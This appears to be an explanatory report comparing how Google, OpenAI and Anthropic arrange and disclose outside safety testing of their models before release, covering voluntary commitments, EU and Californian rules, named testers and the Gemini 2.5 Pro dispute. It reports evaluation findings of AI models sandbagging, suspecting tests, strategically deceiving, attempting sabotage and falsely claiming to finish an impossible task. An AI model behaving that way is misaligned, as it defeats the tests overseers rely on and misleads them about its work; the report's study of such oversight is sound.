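# How Google's Outside Testing of AI Models Before Release Compares with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

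## What outside testing before release is and where companies report it

Outside testing before release means that an AI developer lets a separate organisation check a new model for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour or weak safeguards before customers or the public can use it. Official documents call it pre-deployment testing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude models, all report that outsiders test their strongest models in this way. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, manages this work for the company and also writes the safety documents for Gemini.

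The argument for outside testing is mostly about incentives. Developers know their own models better than outsiders do, but they also design their own safety tests and decide what to disclose, and a bad result can lead to an expensive delay. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, argues that this tempts companies to choose lenient test conditions or under-report alarming results, while regulators and the public have little means of noticing. Outsiders can also bring expertise, since an AI company may employ few people with professional experience handling dangerous pathogens or breaking into power grid networks.

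Each outside tester with access to an unreleased model adds a way it could leak, and each week of testing delays sales by a week. Companies therefore have reason to keep tests short and limit access.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a rulebook for makers of general-purpose AI, singles out four risks: a model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it might help with large cyber-attacks; it might manipulate large numbers of people, or a few powerful ones; or humans might lose the ability to direct it, change it or shut it down. For weapons and hacking, testers mainly want to know how much easier the model would make an attack. For loss of control, they look for warning signs such as deception, self-replication and resistance to correction. Deception is the most troublesome of these because it can make the other tests unreliable.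 A model that detects an evaluation may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Safeguards need separate tests. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and add safety filters, which are separate systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Testers try to get past both with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

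### How a test runs

The company first chooses testers to examine the risks it is worried about and signs confidentiality agreements with them. It then gives them access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. Customers may get a different version, because training often continues during testing. The testers usually send prompts to the model through an interface, while the model stays on the company's computers.

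How much outside testers can learn depends heavily on which version of a model they can use. A biologist learns little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. Some testers therefore get a helpful-only model, which has no safety filters and has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also get the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, which can help them tell a genuine mistake from sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

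The testers then adapt their tasks to the model, run them many times, and read the transcripts for software bugs and stray refusals that would lower the score. They also try to bring out the model's best performance with better prompts, extra tools or more computing time. The Commission's Code sets a sensible minimum, which is that evaluators should get at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could. To test safeguards, the testers switch to the protected version of the model and attack it.

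The testers report their findings to the company. Its staff compare these and the internal results with the thresholds in the company's safety policy, which are the levels of model ability at which the policy requires stronger protection. The testers' role is advisory, and the company decides whether to improve its filters, send the testers a newer checkpoint, restrict the release, postpone it or go ahead. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave testers early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and later the final launch candidates.

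### Who does the testing

The two government bodies that matter most are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. UK AISI tests advanced models for the British government. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules pointed out that it has no regulation to enforce, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of those rules. UK AISI therefore sees unreleased models only if companies let it.

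Private testers fall roughly into three groups. The first studies how models behave when they act on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming and strategic deception, and METR looks for risks from models that automate AI research or escape human control. Testers in the second group each specialise in one dangerous field, such as biology for SecureBio and cybersecurity for Irregular. The third group, which includes Gray Swan and FAR.AI, specialises in attacking safeguards and mainly looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden topics.

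### Where each company reports it

OpenAI and Anthropic each report most of their outside testing in a system card, a long document released with the model that covers its abilities, limits and safety tests. The outside testing is described in the chapters on particular risks, so readers have to search for it. For example, the Future of Life Institute drew its account of outside testing on Claude Opus 4.7 from six pages in two separate parts of Anthropic's system card. Anthropic also has a "transparency hub" on its website, where it sends people who ask about outside testing.

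Google spreads the same kind of information over two documents, a model card and a longer Frontier Safety Framework report. The report sets out whether a Gemini model reaches the danger thresholds in Google's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which has had several versions since May 2024 and reached version 3.1 in April 2026. According to Google DeepMind's website, the safety reports contain the full evaluation results and the model cards summarise them. Google is vague about outsiders, saying that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

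The split between Gemini model cards and longer reports can mislead readers comparing the companies. A model card that names no outside tester is weak evidence that there was none, because the longer report may name one. A system card of a few hundred pages also has more room to mention testers than a summary does, regardless of how much testing took place.

### What the companies have promised, and what binds them

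The oldest of the promises dates from July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight voluntary commitments, and EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made them, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Item 1 commits them to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The testing covers biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber abilities, tool use and self-replication, and the companies promise to involve independent experts for all major public releases within scope. Item 6 commits them to publishing a report on each significant new model that includes the safety evaluations they carried out. According to KTVZ's news report *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time all of the companies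 had jointly agreed to let outside experts test their models before release.

The voluntary commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so smaller or cheaper releases fall outside them. No authority enforces them. The companies meant them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so one could argue that they have partly expired now that European and Californian rules are in force. Anthropic, at least, still sends people to a web page about its commitments, though.

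In May 2024 sixteen companies, again including these three, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which it announced with South Korea. Under item I, a company's risk assessments should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", by evaluators such as independent third parties, the company's home government and other bodies that government considers suitable. Under item VIII, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models.

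Read strictly, item VIII requires only an explanation, so a company that gave no government access to its model could comply by saying so. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For all three companies that is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London, so the Seoul text gives CAISI a clearer role than UK AISI. These commitments are also voluntary, but critics have still accused Google of breaking them.

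The firmest requirements come from the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply, but providers that don't sign it must still satisfy the Act some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories.

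Appendix 3.5 of the Code is the strongest text on outside testing that any of the three companies has accepted. Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and bring no materially different danger. This exception would suit a smaller version of an existing model but would be hard to claim for a new flagship. The second is for a company that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. The company must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risks are acceptable.

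Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluators should receive:

- access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model;
- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives the model), relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days as the example of what suits most risks and methods;
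- adequate computing power, staff and engineering support.

Companies also may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Being paid for the work does not clearly make an evaluator dependent, though a small firm that relies on the company for most of its income might be. These rules give government institutes no special role, and a company can meet Appendix 3.5 using only private testers.

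Before a release, the company prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, the report must describe the access that outside evaluators got and whether their input affected the decision to release. It must include any reports they wrote, as far as confidentiality allows, or justify why no outsider took part. The company must publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore know a good deal about Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's testers that the companies' public documents omit.

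The duties began in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for a year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply. The Commission has announced that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Enforcement has begun modestly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026.

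California's law requires less, but companies must publish what it requires. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all well above the revenue threshold and almost certainly above the computing threshold. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can do this in a system card or model card. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

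SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside testers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, described the duty as disclosing the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any". But each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks its own framework. A firm promise of outside testing is therefore enforceable in California, but a promise to involve outsiders "where appropriate" would be hard to enforce.

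As of December 2026, the Code and SB 53 have legal force for all three companies, while a company that breaks the White House or Seoul commitments risks only its reputation. The Code calls for outside testing, and SB 53 does not, though it requires a company to disclose how far outsiders were involved.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The companies' documents differ so much in form that the closest thing to a like-for-like record is a questionnaire the Future of Life Institute sends to companies for its AI Safety Index, which periodically gives them letter grades. Seven of the questions cover outside testing of each company's most capable released model.

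| Subject of the question | Answers on offer |
|---|---|
| Whether independent organisations tested the model | No; or yes, with their names and the risks they covered |
| Independence of each tester | Financial, governance and commercial ties |
| Deepest access any tester had | Ordinary access with the usual filters; filters off; helpful-only or base model; fine-tuning without safety checks; direct access to activations or weights |
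| Longest continuous access | Bands from under one week to over five weeks |
| Publication of findings | Six arrangements, from free publication after release to findings that stay internal |
| Limits on the number of queries | None; above the public limit; equal to it; below it |
| Logging of testers' work | Kept; not kept; other |

A further question, in the part on use inside the company, concerns whether outside tests finished before staff gained broad access to the model.

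The companies answer for themselves and the Institute prints what they write, so the answers are better evidence of what a company is willing to state than of what happened. They are still some evidence of what happened, because SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and a survey answer arguably counts as such a statement. In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI and Google answered all seven questions. Anthropic answered only those on who tested the model and on publication, but its blanks may reflect reluctance to fill in a form more than a lack of testing. The questionnaire's printed introduction names older models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the answers cover GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

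The survey and the companies' own documents contain enough information to compare Google with OpenAI and Anthropic on five measures. The first is which testers a company names, because a reader can ask a named tester what it did. The second is whether UK AISI or CAISI tested the model before release. The third is testers' access, including which version of the model and what inside information they could use. The fourth is how many weeks they had, and whether those weeks came early enough to affect the release decision. The fifth is who writes the public account of the testing, and who can cut sentences from it.

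## How many outside testers each company names

OpenAI names more outside testers than Google and Anthropic combined. For the models that the Future of Life Institute compared in November 2025, OpenAI named nine organisations, Anthropic two and Google none. For those in the Summer 2026 edition of the comparison, OpenAI named seven, Anthropic one and Google three. Google gave its three names only in the Institute's survey, not in the model card.

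An organisation counts here if the company names it as having tested that particular model before release. The table below also shows where the company named it, because a name in a system card is easier to find than one in a survey answer. Outsiders with other roles don't count. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners who commented on real uses of the model, and a council of cybersecurity advisers, but neither group's job was to look for dangerous abilities. An organisation also doesn't count just because the company ran its test, as Google did when it gave Gemini 3 Pro a virology exam from SecureBio.

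METR is the hardest case because OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly. OpenAI says METR was short of capacity and already had a longer pilot project with it on automated AI research and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute lists METR with the qualification "not directly for GPT 5.5", and the rule excludes it.

| Round | Model | Named testers | Where the names appear |
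|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 9 | Future of Life Institute's table |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | Future of Life Institute's table |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | Google mentions testers without naming them |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 7 | Five in the system card, two more in the survey |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | Survey, and system card as the Future of Life Institute reads it |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | Survey only |
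| Newest flagships | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Not checked | |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Not checked | |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | Not established | The safety report has sections on outside testing |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not established | No entry in Google DeepMind's list of model cards on 23 November 2026 |

The companies' documents confirm the entries for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts for GPT-5 and the two Claude models are based on the Institute's reading of company documents and on the companies' survey answers. "Not checked" means only that the count leaves out the model, not that the company named no outside testers.

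Evidence for the newest flagships is limited. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed an addendum to a GPT-6 Astra system card in late November 2026, so that model has a card that could name outside testers. The card for GPT-5.6, which came between the last two rounds, names at least two. UK AISI has one section on alignment and another on monitorability, which is how well people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning, and Apollo Research has a section on sandbagging. OpenAI was evidently still naming testers at that point.

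### Which risks the testers covered

The nine testers OpenAI named for GPT-5 were SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI and Microsoft's AI Red Team. The GPT-5.5 list has seven, the same group without METR and Microsoft. Pattern Labs is now called Irregular. For GPT-5, METR tested whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself without permission or sabotage work. Microsoft's team covered harmful content and psychological and social harm as well as the most serious dangers.

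The Summer 2026 models compare as follows. A dash means that the company did not name the organisation.

| Tester | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyber abilities and cyber safeguards | Cyber abilities and misaligned behaviour | – |
| CAISI | Biological and cyber abilities | – | – |
| Apollo Research | Sandbagging, scheming, deception and sabotage | – | Risk not stated |
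| SecureBio | Biological abilities | – | – |
| Irregular | Cyber abilities | – | – |
| Gray Swan | Universal jailbreaks | – | – |
| FAR.AI | Universal jailbreaks | – | – |
| Dreadnode | – | – | Risk not stated |
| Vaultis | – | – | Risk not stated |

OpenAI credits the two government institutes with slightly more testing in its survey answer than in its system card. In the survey, it says both tested cyber, biological and chemical abilities as well as safeguards. In the card, it describes only cyber work by UK AISI, and tests of biological and cyber abilities by CAISI. The table follows the card wherever the card has an entry.

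The card also describes how one named tester, SecureBio, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. SecureBio gave them written biology questions and longer tasks using tools, and questioned them by hand in open conversation. On the written questions, the later checkpoint beat every human expert score. In conversation, the checkpoints recognised high-risk requests and gave only brief, general answers, but SecureBio did not systematically test whether jailbreaks could get around this caution. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan something sophisticated remained a critical concern.

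Irregular used two sets of hacking challenges, one testing single skills and one testing long attacks with many steps. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 long challenges, while GPT-5.4 solved 5. The average success rate on the long challenges was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for GPT-5.4. Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 would significantly help a novice or moderately skilled attacker, though it still saw weaknesses, such as in avoiding detection.

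When Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model claimed to have finished it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was also the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag in any of Apollo's tests of delayed subversion. That result is less reassuring because the model showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of samples from a related sandbagging test. Apollo still found no evidence that scheming made GPT-5.5 substantially more likely to cause a catastrophe than the earlier models it tested.

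Anthropic's named testers have tested fewer areas. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they were UK AISI and Apollo Research, and both looked for misalignment, such as self-preservation, deception and awareness of being in a test. For Claude Opus 4.7 the only named tester was UK AISI, which did open-ended cyber testing and audited the model's behaviour. The Institute's tables list no named outsider who tested either Claude model for help with biological weapons. Such testing may still have taken place, because Anthropic's system cards could contain names that the Institute did not class as outside testers.

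Google told the Institute that outsiders had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for all four of the main risks in the Code of Practice. It said it had worked with "a diverse group of external experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis", but did not match the names to the risks. Judging by their specialities, Apollo probably tested for loss of control and Dreadnode, a security company, for cyber risks. The word "including" suggests that there were others, so three is a minimum. But the sentence could describe Google's testers in general, and the only reason to count all three for Gemini 3.1 Pro is that the question was about that model.

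### Google's move from anonymous to named testers

Google has described outside testing since its 2023 technical report on Gemini 1.0, which referred to a small set of independent groups. But in the spring of 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, a Google spokesperson did not answer that question.

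Google published the model card on 16 April without mentioning outside testing. On 28 April it updated the card to mention "third party external testers", with no detail about who they were. This account comes from a timeline for an open letter by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) puts the card's section on outside evaluations at half a page out of 17.

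Google disclosed somewhat more later in 2025. According to the Institute's November table, the Gemini 2.5 Pro testers included civil society groups and companies, and their tests covered autonomous systems, cybersecurity, weapons and risks to society. Readers still had no way to contact any of the testers.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, contains much more about the testing and still no testers' names. Google describes outside tests in every risk area:

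- On chemical and biological weapons, experts acted out attack scenarios. They found that the model might save trained people time but was of little use to others, and sometimes made things worse for them.
- On radiological and nuclear weapons, testers rated the potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades.
- On cyber, testers found the model faster than people at some well-defined tasks, but weaker on hard ones.
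- On manipulation, a large automated evaluation of about 75,000 prompts covered extremism and harm to democracy, and few of the answers were overtly harmful.
- On AI research, testers found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but not consistently successful at complex sabotage.
- On misalignment, testers found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances.

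This testing is serious, and Google included some unflattering results. But Google attributes nearly all of it to "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader cannot tell how many organisations did the work. Panoplia Laboratories, the only outside laboratory the report names, ran a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. That trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Panoplia does not count as a tester of Gemini 3 Pro.

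On 11 December 2025, a little over three weeks after publishing the Gemini 3 Pro model card, Google named some of its private testers, apparently for the first time. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), a post on Google DeepMind's website, says that Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" tested the company's models, including Gemini 3. The post names them in one sentence near the end and does not state who tested what, or whether they did so before release.

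The next model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, names no outside testers and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail. California's SB 53 was in force by then, and it requires disclosures for substantially modified versions of older models as well as new ones. Google could argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro is too close to its predecessor to qualify, although it did run a full evaluation of the new model. Even if the law applied, Google would have had to disclose only the extent of outside testers' involvement, not their names.

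Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has five sections on outside testing: a general one on independent external safety testing, one on working with other third parties, and one each under weapons, cyber and manipulation. Going by the page numbers, each takes up about a page, roughly ten times the space Google gave the subject in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The headings do not show whether Google names the testers in the text.

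Google's division between independent testers and other third parties is still welcome, since its Gemini 3 Pro report put all outside testing under one label. The European Commission's Code of Practice asks for independent evaluators, and readers need to know which outsiders Google considers independent to judge whether it meets that request. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page had an entry for Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon, so it offered no card from which to count Carbon's outside testers.

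### Google's reason for its choice and the case for names

Google says in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it chooses outside testers for their subject expertise and their experience of evaluating models, and that the testers set their own methods. These criteria are sensible. A tester who knows nuclear physics but has never evaluated a language model may mistake a badly worded prompt for a lack of knowledge in the model. But Google gives no reason in that passage for leaving the organisations anonymous, and their expertise is weak assurance when nobody outside the company can check their record.

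Critics object mainly that Google does not name its outside testers. One comment on the newsletter thezvi, about a later release than Gemini 2.5, credited Google with publishing safety results on time but said it was impossible to understand why the testers were unnamed. The writer could only hope they were reputable. In its grading criteria, the Future of Life Institute also treats the identity and qualifications of outside testers as evidence of how strong a company's practice is.

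Names also let a reader follow a tester from one model to the next. Apollo Research appears for OpenAI in both rounds, for Anthropic in the first and for Google in the second, so a reader can ask Apollo whether it ran similar tests on each company's models. A named organisation has its own reputation at stake in how the company describes the testing. If Google had misdescribed an anonymous tester's finding, the tester would have had to reveal itself to object.

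There are also reasons to keep testers anonymous. A list of testers would help people who want to get an unreleased model with its filters off, and a small laboratory with such access may not have much security. Some testers may prefer not to be named. Even OpenAI leaves some testers anonymous. In the GPT-5.5 card, it describes campaigns by outside experts to break its cyber safeguards but doesn't name the experts, although the survey answer suggests that Gray Swan and FAR.AI did at least some of this kind of work.

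But security does not convincingly explain Google's former practice. OpenAI had been naming its biology and cyber testers for some time without obvious harm, and Google itself published three names in December 2025. A company can withhold the names of one or two testers who need protection and name the rest.

The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, records that Google is similarly vague about the Gemini app, referring to "external raters" who take part in red-teaming. These raters may well be contract workers rather than an independent organisation, but it is impossible to tell without a name.

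### Who pays the testers

Google pays its outside testers for their time. It told the Institute that it checks each tester's independence, including commercial dependence and governance ties, and that it has measures to ensure that payment never depends on the conclusions. Google did not say what the checks found for any particular tester.

OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, either with a fee or with credits that cover the cost of using the model. Some decline, depending on their organisation's philosophy. The Institute's source for this is OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which argues that outside assessments validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. OpenAI also promises that payment never depends on the result.

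Unlike Google, OpenAI answered the Institute's question about independence tester by tester. It claims no financial ties for only three organisations: CAISI, UK AISI and METR. For Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio it claims only that there are no governance ties. It makes no statement about Gray Swan or FAR.AI. Since METR did not test GPT-5.5, only two of the seven named testers clearly meet the survey's own definition of an independent organisation, which is one with no financial or governance ties to the company. (OpenAI gives free credits to all of its testers and does not regard these as a financial incentive.)

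Anthropic did not answer the question. It names only one outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7, a government body, so the usual concern that a testing firm needs the company's money hardly applies.

Paid testers are not necessarily compromised. Evaluating a model takes weeks of skilled work, and if companies paid nothing, only governments and well-funded charities could afford to do it. Financial auditors also take fees from the firms they audit. According to the Institute's summary, Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Developers can pay the auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the outcome, but neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

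By that standard Microsoft would be an unsuitable judge of OpenAI, since it has invested billions in the company and sells access to its models. Its red team is not as free as an outsider to embarrass OpenAI, though it may be excellent and has good reason to find faults in a model that Microsoft is about to offer its own customers. Without Microsoft, the count for GPT-5 is eight.

Neither company's promise about payment covers future work, so a company could pay a tester in full for an alarming report and then not invite it back. Naming testers partly remedies this by letting outsiders notice who disappears from the list. When METR dropped out for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a reason. Apollo Research is on the Institute's list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not for Claude Opus 4.7, so a journalist could ask Anthropic why. Google's disclosures didn't let outsiders make the same comparison between Gemini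 2.5 Pro and its successor.

### What the number of names is worth

The number of testers a company names is a fair measure of how open it is about its testing, but it doesn't reliably show how much testing took place. The companies rank in a different order when the Summer 2026 models are scored in other ways.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers named anywhere | 7 | 1 | 3 |
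| Testers named in the company's own safety document | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Named testers for which the company claims no financial ties | 2 | None stated | None stated |
| The Code of Practice's four main risks that outsiders tested | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Google comes last on the second line and first on the fourth. It leads on the fourth because of harmful manipulation, which none of the named testers of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 covered. The evidence for that lead is thin, just one sentence in a survey answer, but it is believable because Google had described an outside test of manipulation in some detail for Gemini 3 Pro a few months earlier.

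The fourth line also makes companies that spread their testing thinly look better, because additional testers on the same risk don't increase the number of risks covered. They are still worth having, since one may catch what another misses. Three organisations separately examined GPT-5.5's cyber abilities and could in principle have contradicted one another. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro may describe the work of just one organisation in each area, in which case no other outside tester could catch what that organisation missed.

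A single tester can also do more than several others combined. UK AISI's work on Claude Opus 4.7 included hacking and a search for misaligned behaviour, with the model's full chain of thought available for analysis. That is arguably worth more than the work of a handful of firms that each spend a few days on jailbreaks, but it adds only one to Anthropic's count.

Document length does not explain why OpenAI names more outside testers than Anthropic. OpenAI's 43-page card names five, while Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to at least 117 pages and names one, by the Institute's reading. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, called OpenAI's card "stingy" beside Anthropic's. He was referring to the whole document, and he has a point, because a company can name several testers and still publish rather little about its model. Anthropic seems to publish more about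 its model while naming fewer testers.

A company can also name more organisations without getting more outside testing. In the Summer 2026 survey, Meta named eight for its model Muse Spark, one more than OpenAI named for GPT-5.5. Four of the eight, including the consultancy Deloitte, appear under a general biological defence heading, which covers help with designing experiments and interpreting results. Some of that help is advice to Meta's own evaluators, which a stricter count would leave out.

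## Whether government institutes test the models before release

Two of the seven outside testers that OpenAI named for GPT-5.5 are government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, and they are the only two that clearly have no financial ties to the company. Government testers can also consult people private firms rarely reach, such as weapons scientists and intelligence analysts, and can brief ministers before release. But both institutes rely on voluntary access, so they can do this only if the company hands over the model in time.

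OpenAI has the fullest record of letting government institutes test its models before release, and Google has the thinnest. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute, now called CAISI, in August 2024. Google signed one in May 2026, and the gap has narrowed since then. Google has worked with UK AISI since 2023, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before giving the institute the model, and it took five months to say so. The US government's role also changed in summer 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that the government had helped to test.

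### The 2024 agreements and the joint test of o1

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and left release decisions to the companies.

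Within months the American and British institutes were testing models together, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* clearly describes what such a test involves.

The institutes ran separate but complementary tests of o1's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. In the simplest tests, staff asked the model questions with known answers. Another model usually graded its answers, and a person checked the grades. In other tests, staff gave o1 software tools and a virtual computer and let it work on a task until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Scientists also watched the model work to judge its strengths and weaknesses in more detail. o1 performed about as well as two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except on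 some cryptography problems.

On the American side, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency worked on the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security worked on biology. A private tester would struggle to match that help. UK AISI tested o1 on 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private, which makes it less likely that the answers were in its training data.

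The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so staff rewrote prompts and added ways for it to recover from errors. NIST acknowledges that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher on many of the tests, and it calls the findings preliminary because time and resources were limited. Still, OpenAI received the findings before it released the model, which is the minimum that testing before release should achieve.

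Google had no such agreement with the US institute. But Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. They do not say whether the institute received those models before release.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, labelling it "experimental". It was arguably the most capable model any company had released. Google published nothing about its safety testing that day. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the model had no model card because the company considered the release experimental.

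A Google DeepMind spokesperson first told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release, through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was on its way. Fortune had also asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, but the spokesperson did not address that question.

The card came on 16 April, three weeks after the release, so the public had been using the model with no published test results. The six-page card did not mention outside testing until Google revised it on 28 April. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, told Fortune that the late, thin card suggested Google had not finished its safety tests when it released its strongest model. He also offered a milder explanation, that Google had finished the tests but now held back results until a model was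 available to all its users.

Google had said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version of the model, and it published a longer report in late June. PauseAI found that none of the reports Google published between April and June named the outside testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

On 2 July a British parliamentarian asked the government whether it thought Google had kept the promises it made at the Seoul summit. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied five days later that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that UK AISI was continuing to talk to Google DeepMind and the other big developers about their safety frameworks.

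On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed by 60 UK lawmakers, including Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports the main complaints: the late card, the lack of substance about outside evaluations, and Google's refusal to confirm whether UK AISI had taken part. In the letter, PauseAI (2025) also rejected Google's defence of its timing, arguing that calling the model "experimental" did not release the company from its obligations once the public could use it.

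The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable for every future release. They also wanted it to disclose which government agencies and independent testers were involved each time, and the exact dates of their tests.

Google gave two news outlets different answers. A spokesperson told Nolan at Fortune that the company was keeping its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders check its models for safety, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". A spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared the model with UK AISI only after its release on 25 March. The spokesperson also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside experts who had received it. Google named them again in a blog post in December 2025.

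The two answers are compatible, but the one to Fortune is misleading by itself. Google told Fortune that the checks were part of its "development process", so a reader would reasonably conclude that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release, which the answer to TIME rules out.

Google says UK AISI tested the model after 25 March, on a date it did not give. That was too late to influence the decision to put the model online. Google did not disclose the institute's involvement until late August, after five months and at least one direct question from journalists. None of the replies covers the US institute, so that half of Fortune's question from April has had no public answer.

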